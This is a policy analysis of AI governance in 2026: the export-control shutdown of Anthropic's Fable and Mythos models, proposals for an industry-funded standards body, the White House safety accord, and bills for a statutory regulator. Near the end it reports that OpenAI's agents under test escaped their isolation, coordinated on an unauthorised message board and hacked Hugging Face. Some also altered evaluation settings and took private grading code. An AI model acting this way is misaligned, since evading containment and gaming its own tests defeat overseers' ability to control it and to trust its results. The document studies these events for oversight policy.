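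Such a notice, which lawyers call an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without public consultation. The department has sent similar letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, but no earlier letter was as broad as this one. Section 744.22 covers military intelligence uses by users from a defined set of countries, including Russia and China. Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality and, as the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, did not explain which military intelligence uses the models enabled.

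The harder question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. A company exports an item by sending it out of the country. It also makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, because the law treats the release as an export to that person's home country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) applies these rules separately to a model's weights, its answers and its use over the internet.

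The weights are the easiest case because they are the technology itself. Giving a copy to a foreign engineer at Anthropic would probably count as a release. A control on weights alone would not affect ordinary users, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

The models' answers are harder to classify. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so a detailed answer about building a cyberweapon might qualify, and a government could perhaps restrict answers of that kind. But Lutnick's letter did not identify any such answers. It named the two models and covered every use of them, including help with an essay.

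The remaining case is the use of a model over the internet, which is what Anthropic sells. A user sends a prompt and gets a reply, without seeing the weights, the architecture or the source code. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in a 2016 rule it said that potential access to technology is not a release. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that members did not think existing law covered such use.

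The Commerce Department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of this. If a competitor can extract a model's abilities by using it enough, then use starts to look like a transfer of technology. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, the version that a computer runs, yet the regulations leave object code out of the deemed-export rule. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should count as a transfer of technology for AI models but not for other programs.

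On 15 June, the day before Bloomberg published the letter, Rozenshtein called the government's legal authority plausible but already doubted that remote use was an export. The Harvard Law Review essay similarly calls it a stretch to treat a chat with a model as a release. The directive's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees who handle the weights and weakest for the public.

The alternatives have problems too. A Biden administration rule put model weights on the export control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but Congress has barred its use against "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

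### How a company could challenge an order

Anthropic could have applied for a licence, as offered in the letter, or appealed within the department. But under the export regulations, an appeal goes to the under secretary who runs the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler. S&P Global (2026) reports that Kessler told a House committee in July that the controls on Anthropic had gone through no interagency review and that none was required.

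Export-control decisions are harder than usual to challenge in court because the Export Control Reform Act exempts most of them from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to argue that an agency acted arbitrarily. A challenger can still argue that the department exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, though the constitutional argument is unsettled. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as protected speech, but wants any licensing regime to include free-speech protections anyway.

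The first lawsuit came from a customer, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, which sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion argued that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, and that the model and its answers were informational materials. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* records that Legion dropped the case once access returned, so the court never ruled on whether using a model is an export.

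Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon gives some idea of how long litigation takes. In February, after the company sought limits on military use of its models, the administration declared it a "supply chain risk" and ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. Judge Rita Lin ruled in late August that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticism, according to Fortune (2026), which expected the government to fight the ruling. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) described the government's record as "slim". Judges will evidently scrutinize a claim of national security. But that ruling took six months, while negotiation brought Fable back in under three weeks. A company with a new model to sell has good commercial reasons to settle, and a settlement leaves the law just as uncertain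 for the next developer.

### The security case

The government's most persuasive point is that Fable and Mythos are the same model. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Only the safeguards keep Fable's users from those abilities. The official who spoke to Axios wanted the model locked down until the government's national security systems were better protected, which could take a few weeks. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, claimed that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

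The jailbreak looks minor. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same flaws that Fable had found according to Amazon's report. In one case Fable had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including the older and much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but it also says that CAISI's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government's letter gave no details that contradicted this.

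The history between the two sides made suspicion inevitable. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the directive, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that others blame the directive on Anthropic sharing a powerful model with a South Korean telecoms company without White House permission. The general worry about Fable was reasonable, but the known evidence seems far too weak to justify a worldwide shutdown.

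Cutting off foreigners may also be harmful in the long term, because foreign businesses have one more reason to choose Chinese open-weight models if Washington can switch off an American model in an evening. Chinese open-weight models now account for roughly 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. A commentary in Lawfare accepts that export controls on a Mythos-class model could be justifiable, but warns against copying the chip controls, which in its view failed to keep China behind.

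### The argument over licensing

Conner had already argued in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, that the system amounts to licensing. No single step does so alone, Conner writes, but together the steps let the administration set the standards for a new model and decide who gets it early and when the public may have it. OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who also complains of a "de facto licensing regime", expects it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

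The Congressional Research Service read the order more literally, as a voluntary scheme that stops short of formal licensing. That reading of the text is correct, and a developer that skips the review breaks no published rule. But it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. The companies at the August meeting all agreed to the framework, so the meeting did not show what would happen to one that refused.

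A formal licence might constrain officials more, because licensing laws usually come with published criteria, deadlines, reasons for a refusal and a right of appeal. Conner worries that, without these safeguards, a president could hold back one company's model while letting a favoured rival release its own, or could give one political party early access before an election. Both examples are hypothetical, but outsiders would struggle to detect either when the criteria are secret.

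### Steps between inaction and shutdown

Rasser argues that the government used blunt tools because it had no standard way to check a security claim or choose a proportionate remedy. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with emergency powers, enough money and safeguards against industry influence, and wants allied countries to eventually recognise one another's reviews. Rasser answers the likely objection that companies would capture such an agency by arguing that something like capture has already happened, since in June the government acted on one company's unverified claim about another's product. Amazon's position was complicated because it is a large investor in Anthropic and also supplies its computing power.

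Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, under a fair and transparent process set out in law. Conner would allow temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

Officials found milder measures within weeks of the shutdown. They limited Mythos to named organisations, worked with Anthropic on a better classifier for Fable, and asked OpenAI for a short preview. Fable now passes blocked requests to an older model, so users can still get an answer. According to the government, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the directive, and Anthropic refused. If so, they lacked a binding order milder than a ban, such as a deadline for repairing a particular safeguard.

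Choosing the right measure also requires some agreement on how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It rates a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same things. But the companies writing the scale would benefit from low scores, so an outside tester such as CAISI should do the scoring.

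## An industry-funded standards body and the White House accord

On 14 July 2026, two weeks after the Fable shutdown ended, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI research company, Google DeepMind, proposed a more orderly way to review models before release. A private body would test the models, and AI companies would pay for it under the federal government's supervision. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces rules for the industry that funds it. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers. By the end of September, three companies were planning a version without the government, and six had signed an accord with President Trump under which each company arranges its own checks.

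### How FINRA works

FINRA is a non-profit company formed in 2007 by the merger of two older regulators. It oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms and around 600,000 of their staff. Although it is private, its power comes from the Securities Exchange Act, which requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join a registered association. FINRA is the only such association open to ordinary brokers, so a firm that it expels has to leave the business.

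Member firms fund FINRA through fees based on their revenue, trading and staff numbers. Its board includes people from small, medium and large brokerages, but governors from outside the industry must outnumber them.

FINRA's examiners inspect each firm every few years, and riskier firms more often. They read a firm's records, interview staff, and check that it holds enough capital and keeps customers' money separate from its own. A broker who refuses to hand over information can lose the right to work in the industry. FINRA can also fine firms, suspend them or make them repay customers. In 2021 it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay about $70 million, the largest penalty FINRA had ever imposed. It cannot send anyone to prison, so it refers suspected crimes to prosecutors.

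The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises FINRA. FINRA must submit its rules to the SEC, which can also inspect FINRA, remove its directors and overturn its punishments. Anyone who loses at the SEC can go to a federal appeals court. This supervision also makes FINRA's power lawful. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because the Constitution limits how much government power a private body may use unsupervised.

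FINRA and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without finding the enormous fraud in the firm's investment advisory business, which FINRA considered outside its jurisdiction.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis spent months describing the plan to the Trump administration, rival developers and European officials before publishing it. In an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, he called the government's improvised June reviews "a bit of a wake-up call" and said he hoped the new body could open before the end of the year. Most board seats would go to independent members, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, but industry, government and developers of open-source models would also have seats. The body would need a large budget because it would compete with AI companies for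 staff and need a lot of computing power for its tests.

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposes that the body first choose a set of benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models, and fix a threshold on each. A model that met the thresholds would be "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". Smaller developers and universities would be exempt as long as their models did not meet the thresholds.

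This definition avoids the main weakness of a compute threshold, because a model that becomes capable through better algorithms still gets a high score. But the benchmarks have to be run before anyone knows whether the rules apply, and a developer that wanted to avoid review could submit a version that did badly. Hassabis expects developers to want the label for its prestige. That seems plausible for a startup looking for customers, but less plausible for a company in a hurry.

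Frontier Labs would then share each new model with the body up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Testers would measure what the model could do in cyberattacks, biology and other dangerous fields, working with federal agencies and the national laboratories on national security matters. They would also test whether AI agents deceive people or try to bypass their safeguards, and check for good practices such as watermarking AI-generated images and keeping a model's written reasoning readable. The companies would be encouraged to publish technical details, vet key employees and fund enough safety research.

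The body would revise its tests about every quarter and drop any that had become too easy. Developers would help write the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret so that developers could not train models to pass them. A developer that knew the questions on a test for dangerous abilities might instead be tempted to train its model to fail them without removing the ability.

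Once the tests had proved reliable, developers would have to pass them before deploying a model in the United States. Hassabis thinks this could happen quickly, but does not explain what legal power would make the requirement binding. FINRA can exclude a firm because Congress made membership compulsory, but no such law exists for AI. Congress would have to pass one, or the president would have to stretch an existing power, as the Commerce Department did with export controls in June. A federal agency would probably also need to make the final decision on any refusal, given the appeals court's view of FINRA's expulsions.

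Hassabis does not say what would count as a pass either. The dispute over Fable's safeguards showed that a body that measured capabilities perfectly would still have to decide how strong the safeguards must be on a model that can do harm.

The condition would cover foreign models and open-weight models as well as closed American ones. It could stop American companies from selling or hosting a Chinese model that had not passed, but stopping people from downloading the weights would be much harder. Hassabis told Axios that dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities could be in open-source models within 18 months, beyond any government's control.

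### Coordinating a slowdown

Hassabis would let the body tighten its rules if the risks became serious enough, up to "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". This is potentially the body's most important power, but Hassabis mentions it only in part of a sentence.

The case for an industry-funded standards body is that a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, even if all of them would prefer to go more slowly. A common body could ask them all to slow down at once. But an agreement between competitors to delay their products resembles a cartel. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, warns that even sharing safety information directly could break antitrust law, and wants a government or private intermediary to handle the sharing.

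A slowdown that a federal agency had ordered or approved would be easier to defend against an antitrust challenge than one the companies had arranged privately. In 1975 the Supreme Court rejected an antitrust challenge to the New York Stock Exchange's fixed commissions because the SEC had the power to review them. Congress could also settle the matter by writing an exemption.

The body would also struggle to tell whether anyone was cheating on a slowdown. It would see a model at most a month before release, but a slowdown has to restrict training, which happens much earlier. Reports on planned training runs, like those Mulani and Whittlestone suggested to Britain in 2023, would give the body figures to check, and cloud providers could confirm them. Hassabis's plan includes no such reports. A slowdown among American companies also wouldn't bind Chinese ones, though Hassabis hopes the American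 body would lead to shared international standards.

### Five problems with the design

On 17 July Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a similar plan, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Six days later the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a critique by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. Nguyen had been the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, and Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at NIST. The three consider this type of body a reasonable choice but identify five problems that its designers would have to solve.

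Industry funding threatens the body's independence. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare it to the funding of the credit ratings that helped cause the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that issued mortgage bonds paid the agencies that rated them. FINRA's majority of outside governors is meant to prevent this kind of influence, but Nguyen et al. worry about "composition drift", in which the outside governors' own interests gradually change and pull the board away from the public's priorities.

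The comparison with credit ratings is somewhat unfair to Hassabis's plan. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another, so agencies had a reason to be generous. Once review became compulsory, AI companies couldn't choose a different standards body, just as brokers can't choose a different FINRA. They would more likely influence it through its board, staff who hoped to work for them later, and arguments over the size of its budget. During the voluntary stage, though, a company could withdraw from review altogether, which is worse than switching to a more lenient reviewer.

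Unlike FINRA's examinations of brokers, the new body's tests could produce military secrets, such as a finding that a model can break into a power grid. The body would also have early access to every leading developer's models, which would make it a priority target for foreign spies. If intelligence agencies took it over to protect it, it would in practice become an intelligence agency without the usual legal safeguards. If they kept it away from sensitive work, dangerous capabilities might go unexamined until an adversary found them. The obvious compromise is to leave classified testing to CAISI, which already does it, but the new body would then depend on results that it could not fully explain to the public.

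Legitimacy is a problem abroad and at home. European and Asian allies have little reason to accept international standards from a body that American companies pay for. Many Americans care more about jobs, privacy and inequality than about biological weapons, and may not trust testers who ignore those subjects. Hassabis's plan does little about either problem, although independent scientists on the board might help with foreign governments. A narrow remit is still easier to defend on technical grounds, because nobody can test a single model for its effect on inequality.

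The body would also need guaranteed access and skilled staff. Developers currently decide for each release what outside testers may see, and make them sign non-disclosure agreements. FINRA's examiners can demand a broker's records, but Hassabis's body would at first see only what companies offered. Industry money could help more with staffing, since a body with a large budget could pay researchers far more than a government office can. The shortage of skilled researchers is a good argument for setting up the body outside the civil service.

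Measurement may be the hardest of the five. FINRA mostly checks definite facts, such as whether a firm holds enough capital, but there is no settled science for working out everything a model can do. Benchmarks become useless once models reach the top scores, testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are, and a certified system may change the following week. Quarterly revision helps with the benchmark problem but not much with the others.

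Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy recommend splitting the work into three functions with separate structures and finances: specifications, shared testing infrastructure and evaluation. They say no money from AI companies should go into writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The companies should pay for the testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that already runs common benchmarks.

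Industry money does the least damage when it buys equipment that every tester uses, and the most when it pays the people who decide what counts as safe. Hassabis proposes that a single body, mostly funded by industry, develop the assessments and organise the testing. A specification office without industry funding would need another source of money, and Congress has given CAISI little. If the office were small, it could easily end up relying on drafts by better-paid engineers at the companies.

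### Competing private regulators

Ball made a different case for private oversight in 2025. Under this scheme, the government would authorise and supervise several private bodies, and a developer could choose whether to join one. The body would check that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from tort claims (lawsuits seeking compensation for harm) when a customer caused the harm by misusing its model.

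Ball does not expect a government agency to adapt fast enough, and doubts that anyone knows yet which oversight method works best. Several bodies could compete by using different technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Because joining would be optional, each body would also have to offer developers something better than they have under existing law.

The credit-rating comparison does apply here. Developers choosing among regulators would have a reason to pick the most lenient. Ball accepts that there could be a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards against it. Those safeguards would depend on the government watching the private bodies closely, so the scheme would still need officials who understand the technology, though perhaps fewer of them.

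Ball's better argument is for regulating the company instead of the model. Developers update their models almost weekly, so a 30-day review of every version is impossible, and Hassabis does not explain how large a change would require a new review. A body that regulated the company could examine the company's research practices, security and internal processes, and every model it builds, including those it never releases. That would cover the internal use of powerful models, which a review before release mostly misses, much as FINRA missed the other half of Madoff's firm.

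The reward looks less well chosen after the events of 2026. It protects developers when customers misuse a model, but in July OpenAI's own agents hacked Hugging Face during a test. Legal protection is also worth having only if developers fear being sued, and they now have more reason to. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that OpenAI faces a class action over the hack and that Anthropic warned investors in a draft prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wants "robust legal liability" alongside regulation, and would presumably oppose limiting that liability in return for certification.

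### The companies' own authority

Over the summer, a draft White House executive order that would have given a standards body federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the administration. On 24 September the news site The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were going ahead with a standards body without the government. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) summarises the report, which relied on unnamed people familiar with the plan. The three companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027.

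The standards body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. This work is useful, and a private body could start on it without waiting for Congress. But the companies have not said how the body would enforce anything.

FINRA's structure offers limited help to a body without government backing. Nobody would have to join the Authority, and a member that disliked a ruling could leave and keep selling its models. No agency would review the Authority's rules or hear appeals. The Authority would also lack the legal protection that government supervision might give to a coordinated slowdown. Its main sanction would be bad publicity, unless large customers or insurers began to require its approval. Bill Gates said in the same month that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

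The companies originally wanted federal oversight, so their plan is not simply an attempt to avoid it. If the Authority hired a competent staff and developed good tests, a later law could make membership compulsory. The danger is that the Authority's existence would give Congress a reason not to legislate.

### The accord of 29 September

Five days after that report, Trump and six companies signed a simpler agreement. Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had discussed the idea with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. According to Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, Zuckerberg then circulated a draft and Nvidia's Jensen Huang helped gather support. The one-page text is called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, but Trump published it as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his preferred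 term for all AI.

The signatories besides Trump were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Huang. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies had signed voluntary commitments with the Biden administration in 2023, which already included internal and external testing before release.

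webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company commits to "four layers of controls and audits":

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The controls cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and must ensure that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
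- **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- **An external auditor or evaluator.** This independent organisation makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the operating teams and from both sets of auditors, and make sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update standards and best practices, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the steps into law.

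The arrangement closely resembles how listed companies control their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee of the board. It has one advantage over Hassabis's plan in that the controls apply during training as well as deployment, so an auditor could look at a model that the company never meant to release. But the arrangement has no common test, no definition of a frontier model and no stage at which anyone outside the company can refuse approval.

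In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note that the companies were already doing some of these things or had promised to. They quote Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, who is sceptical of relying so much on self-policing and points to the recent hacking incidents. Jia's colleague Shri Narayanan is more favourable and thinks the accord balances regulation with the freedom that innovation needs, including innovation in safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the accord a positive step in many ways but says it leaves other questions unanswered.

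The accord's signatories disagree about how much it settles. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, instead treated it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

### What "morally binding" amounts to

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It has no penalties, and Duball found no announced mechanism for enforcing it. Trump expected the companies to police one another. "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," he told reporters, according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

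Some officials think the accord is stronger than it looks. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Scott Kupor, who helps lead the government's new AI task force, and others argue that outside audits and reports to the board have serious consequences under securities law. The argument is reasonable but limited. Once an auditor has warned a board committee that a control doesn't work, the directors can't claim ignorance. If the company keeps telling investors that its models are under control, it risks shareholder lawsuits and SEC action.

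But securities law protects investors. A business that a rogue agent hacks can't sue under it unless it happens to own shares, and a harm that doesn't affect the share price may fall outside it. The pressure is also weaker on an unlisted company. Fraud rules still apply when OpenAI sells shares privately, but it has postponed its stock market listing, so it doesn't have to make the regular disclosures of a public company. The law also gives a company that fears a damaging report an incentive to give its auditor an easier question.

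Ordinary lawsuits may matter as much, because courts often treat an industry's own standards as evidence of what reasonable care requires. A victim could therefore point to a missing control or an ignored warning. That would give the accord some legal effect after an accident, but only if the victim could get the audit reports.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Within days of the accord, Trump set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who during Trump's first term chaired the SEC, which oversees FINRA. The vice chairs are Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office; Emil Michael, the defence undersecretary; and Andrew Ferguson, whom Trump put in charge of the Federal Trade Commission in 2025.

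The Force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study at its first meeting from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control of models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, lead a working group on the accord.

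Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about hacks, jailbreaks and other failures. This could prove the Force's most useful work, since officials have often learned of incidents late. In one case, a model being tested at Anthropic submitted visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that a State Department spokesman described the incident, which led to the Force's first action. The Force's leaders then told AI companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning is credible mainly because the government shut down two models in June.

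Members of the Force disagree about oversight. According to Curi, Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the voluntary reviews that the Commerce Department now runs. Michael and Sacks worry that new rules would slow development or protect the leading companies from competition. Kupor argues that fixed legislation could become obsolete immediately, and has suggested that the Force might divide AI regulation among existing agencies. That would be very different from the single expert body that Hassabis wanted.

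### Auditors and deadlines

The accord originally had no dates, but the Force and the six companies agreed on some when they met on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them, based on a White House statement. SpaceX appears in place of xAI, which it now owns.

| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
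| Appoint an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene its independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The commitments are still voluntary, and the last is only an aim. But they are specific enough that outsiders can tell whether a company has missed one, which was not true of the accord in September.

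The accord is much less clear about the auditors. They must be in place by the end of December, but they have no deadline for finishing. The accord requires them to be independent but doesn't define independence, so it does not rule out an auditor that also sells the company other services. It also sets no qualifications. An accounting firm could check that a company follows its own procedures, but a technical evaluator such as METR would be better at testing whether a model can get round them.

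The accord also does not specify how much the auditors may see. They will need internal records and probably unreleased models, but each company can negotiate access in its own contract. Their reports go to the company's board committee, and the accord does not require anyone to share them with the government or the public. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment suggest that even a fairly open company might disclose little.

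The order of the deadlines is also odd, because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need minimum standards for the auditors to check. Starting early might let the auditors help write better standards, but they would then be judging their own advice. Each company also writes its own standards, so readers could learn little from a clean report about how one company compares with another.

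Financial auditing had similar weaknesses until the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. Congress then made board audit committees responsible for hiring the auditor, barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and created a public board to inspect auditors. The planned Standards Authority could do part of this for AI by certifying auditors, but the companies being audited would run it, and it may not open until after they have chosen their auditors.

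The Force will have little evidence to work with when it reports. Its 120 days end 12 days after the January deadline. By then the companies should have standards and may have held a first board meeting, but quite possibly no audit will be finished.

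## Proposals for a United States regulator created by law

The September accord has no penalties, and in June the Commerce Department had to stretch an export-control law to stop Anthropic's models. Congress could fix both problems by creating a regulator with defined powers. Four proposals for such a regulator appeared between June and November 2026, but only one is a bill.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint from 2 June, would make CAISI permanent and have it test the most capable models before release. On 23 July Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) with four co-sponsors, two from each party. The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would license private organisations to verify developers' safety work. *Responsible Innovation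 at the Frontier* (2026), an August blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), relies on government examiners instead.

Anthropic's chief executive proposed the most recent design in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), calling it an early outline of possible legislation. It would let the government block training as well as releases, and would limit how fast AI advances. Stanton (2026) sets out its five principles in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*.

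| | OpenAI | FRONTIER Act | ARI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of the most capable models | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties for bigger companies | Developers that reach 10²⁶ FLOP and spend $100 million a year on training | Frontier AI companies |
| What they disclose | Safety frameworks, model reports, incidents involving deployed models | Model reports and incidents; large developers add safety frameworks and summaries of internal risks | Safety frameworks, test results, incidents, quarterly filings on automated AI research | Serious incidents; sensitive details go to evaluators or regulators |
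| Who tests | CAISI before release; certified private assessors periodically | Private auditors, plus licensed verifiers at the largest companies | Government examiners, perhaps joined later by private verifiers | Government agencies or licensed third parties |
| Who can stop a model | The developer | The commerce secretary, with court review later | Senior officials for 72 hours, then a court | The government, under a defined process |
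| How the rules change | CAISI gains duties as it grows | Yearly review of framework rules; the compute threshold can only rise | Periodic review; safety margins cannot fall; the law expires after nine years | Left to the eventual law |

### California's working precedent

California already has a simpler system under SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments. Every three months, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from their internal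 use of models.

Every covered developer, large or small, must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the authorities within 24 hours. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

California cannot easily check whether a developer complies with SB 53, because the law does not require an outside audit and the emergency office receives summaries instead of the underlying test results. If a company misdescribed its practices, the state would probably find out only from a whistleblower or after an accident. Each company also writes its own framework and can weaken it, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that all three leading developers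 have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises in the past two years, and that no outside standard stopped them.

New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. OpenAI wants Congress to use all three as the foundation for a federal law, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". The FRONTIER Act follows much of SB 53's structure but would also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and give it timely access to the records, staff and systems it needs. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the developer, and its fee could not depend on its findings.

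### Checking promises and judging them

An auditor of this kind checks whether a company keeps the commitments in its framework. ARI calls this compliance assurance and distinguishes it from adequacy assurance, an assessment of whether those commitments are good enough. A company with a very weak framework could pass a compliance check.

The FRONTIER Act gives the second job to private firms. Any developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain a licensed "independent verification organization". The verifier would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to say how it will fix any problems, and the verifier would have another seven days to give an opinion on whether the fixes are adequate.

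The bill would have verifiers decide whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it. A verifier might have to weigh new medicines against a small chance of an engineered pandemic. That is mostly a political judgement, and a private contractor is badly placed to make it. One of the better features of ARI's plan is that it would never delegate adequacy decisions, even if a good market in private verifiers developed.

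ARI would let accredited private verifiers help with compliance checks once the government had certified that enough of them existed. At first, a developer would choose one verifier to work alongside the government in each area of risk. Later, the developer would choose one and the government would assign another. Government examiners would permanently do a share of the work so that they could repeat a verifier's tests and notice bad ones.

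### The July break-in at Hugging Face

Developers' own tests can cause harm before a model reaches the public. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation the company was running. METR investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI said that on 19 July five agents also ran commands on its own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code.

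A review before release would not have examined how OpenAI isolated agents during its own tests. In *Americans for Responsible Innovation Releases Framework for Federal AI Governance*, Rocco also points to cyber incidents at Anthropic and Meta, and presents the ARI blueprint as a response to this gap in federal oversight.

Whether a developer would have to report the break-in also depends on how the law defines an incident. As enacted, SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the break-in is not known to have hurt anyone. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get round the developer's controls, but only where this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The FRONTIER Act has no injury requirement, so under it OpenAI would probably have had to report the break-in to the Under Secretary within 72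 hours. OpenAI's own blueprint proposes reporting incidents "involving deployed models", which might exclude an accident during an internal test.

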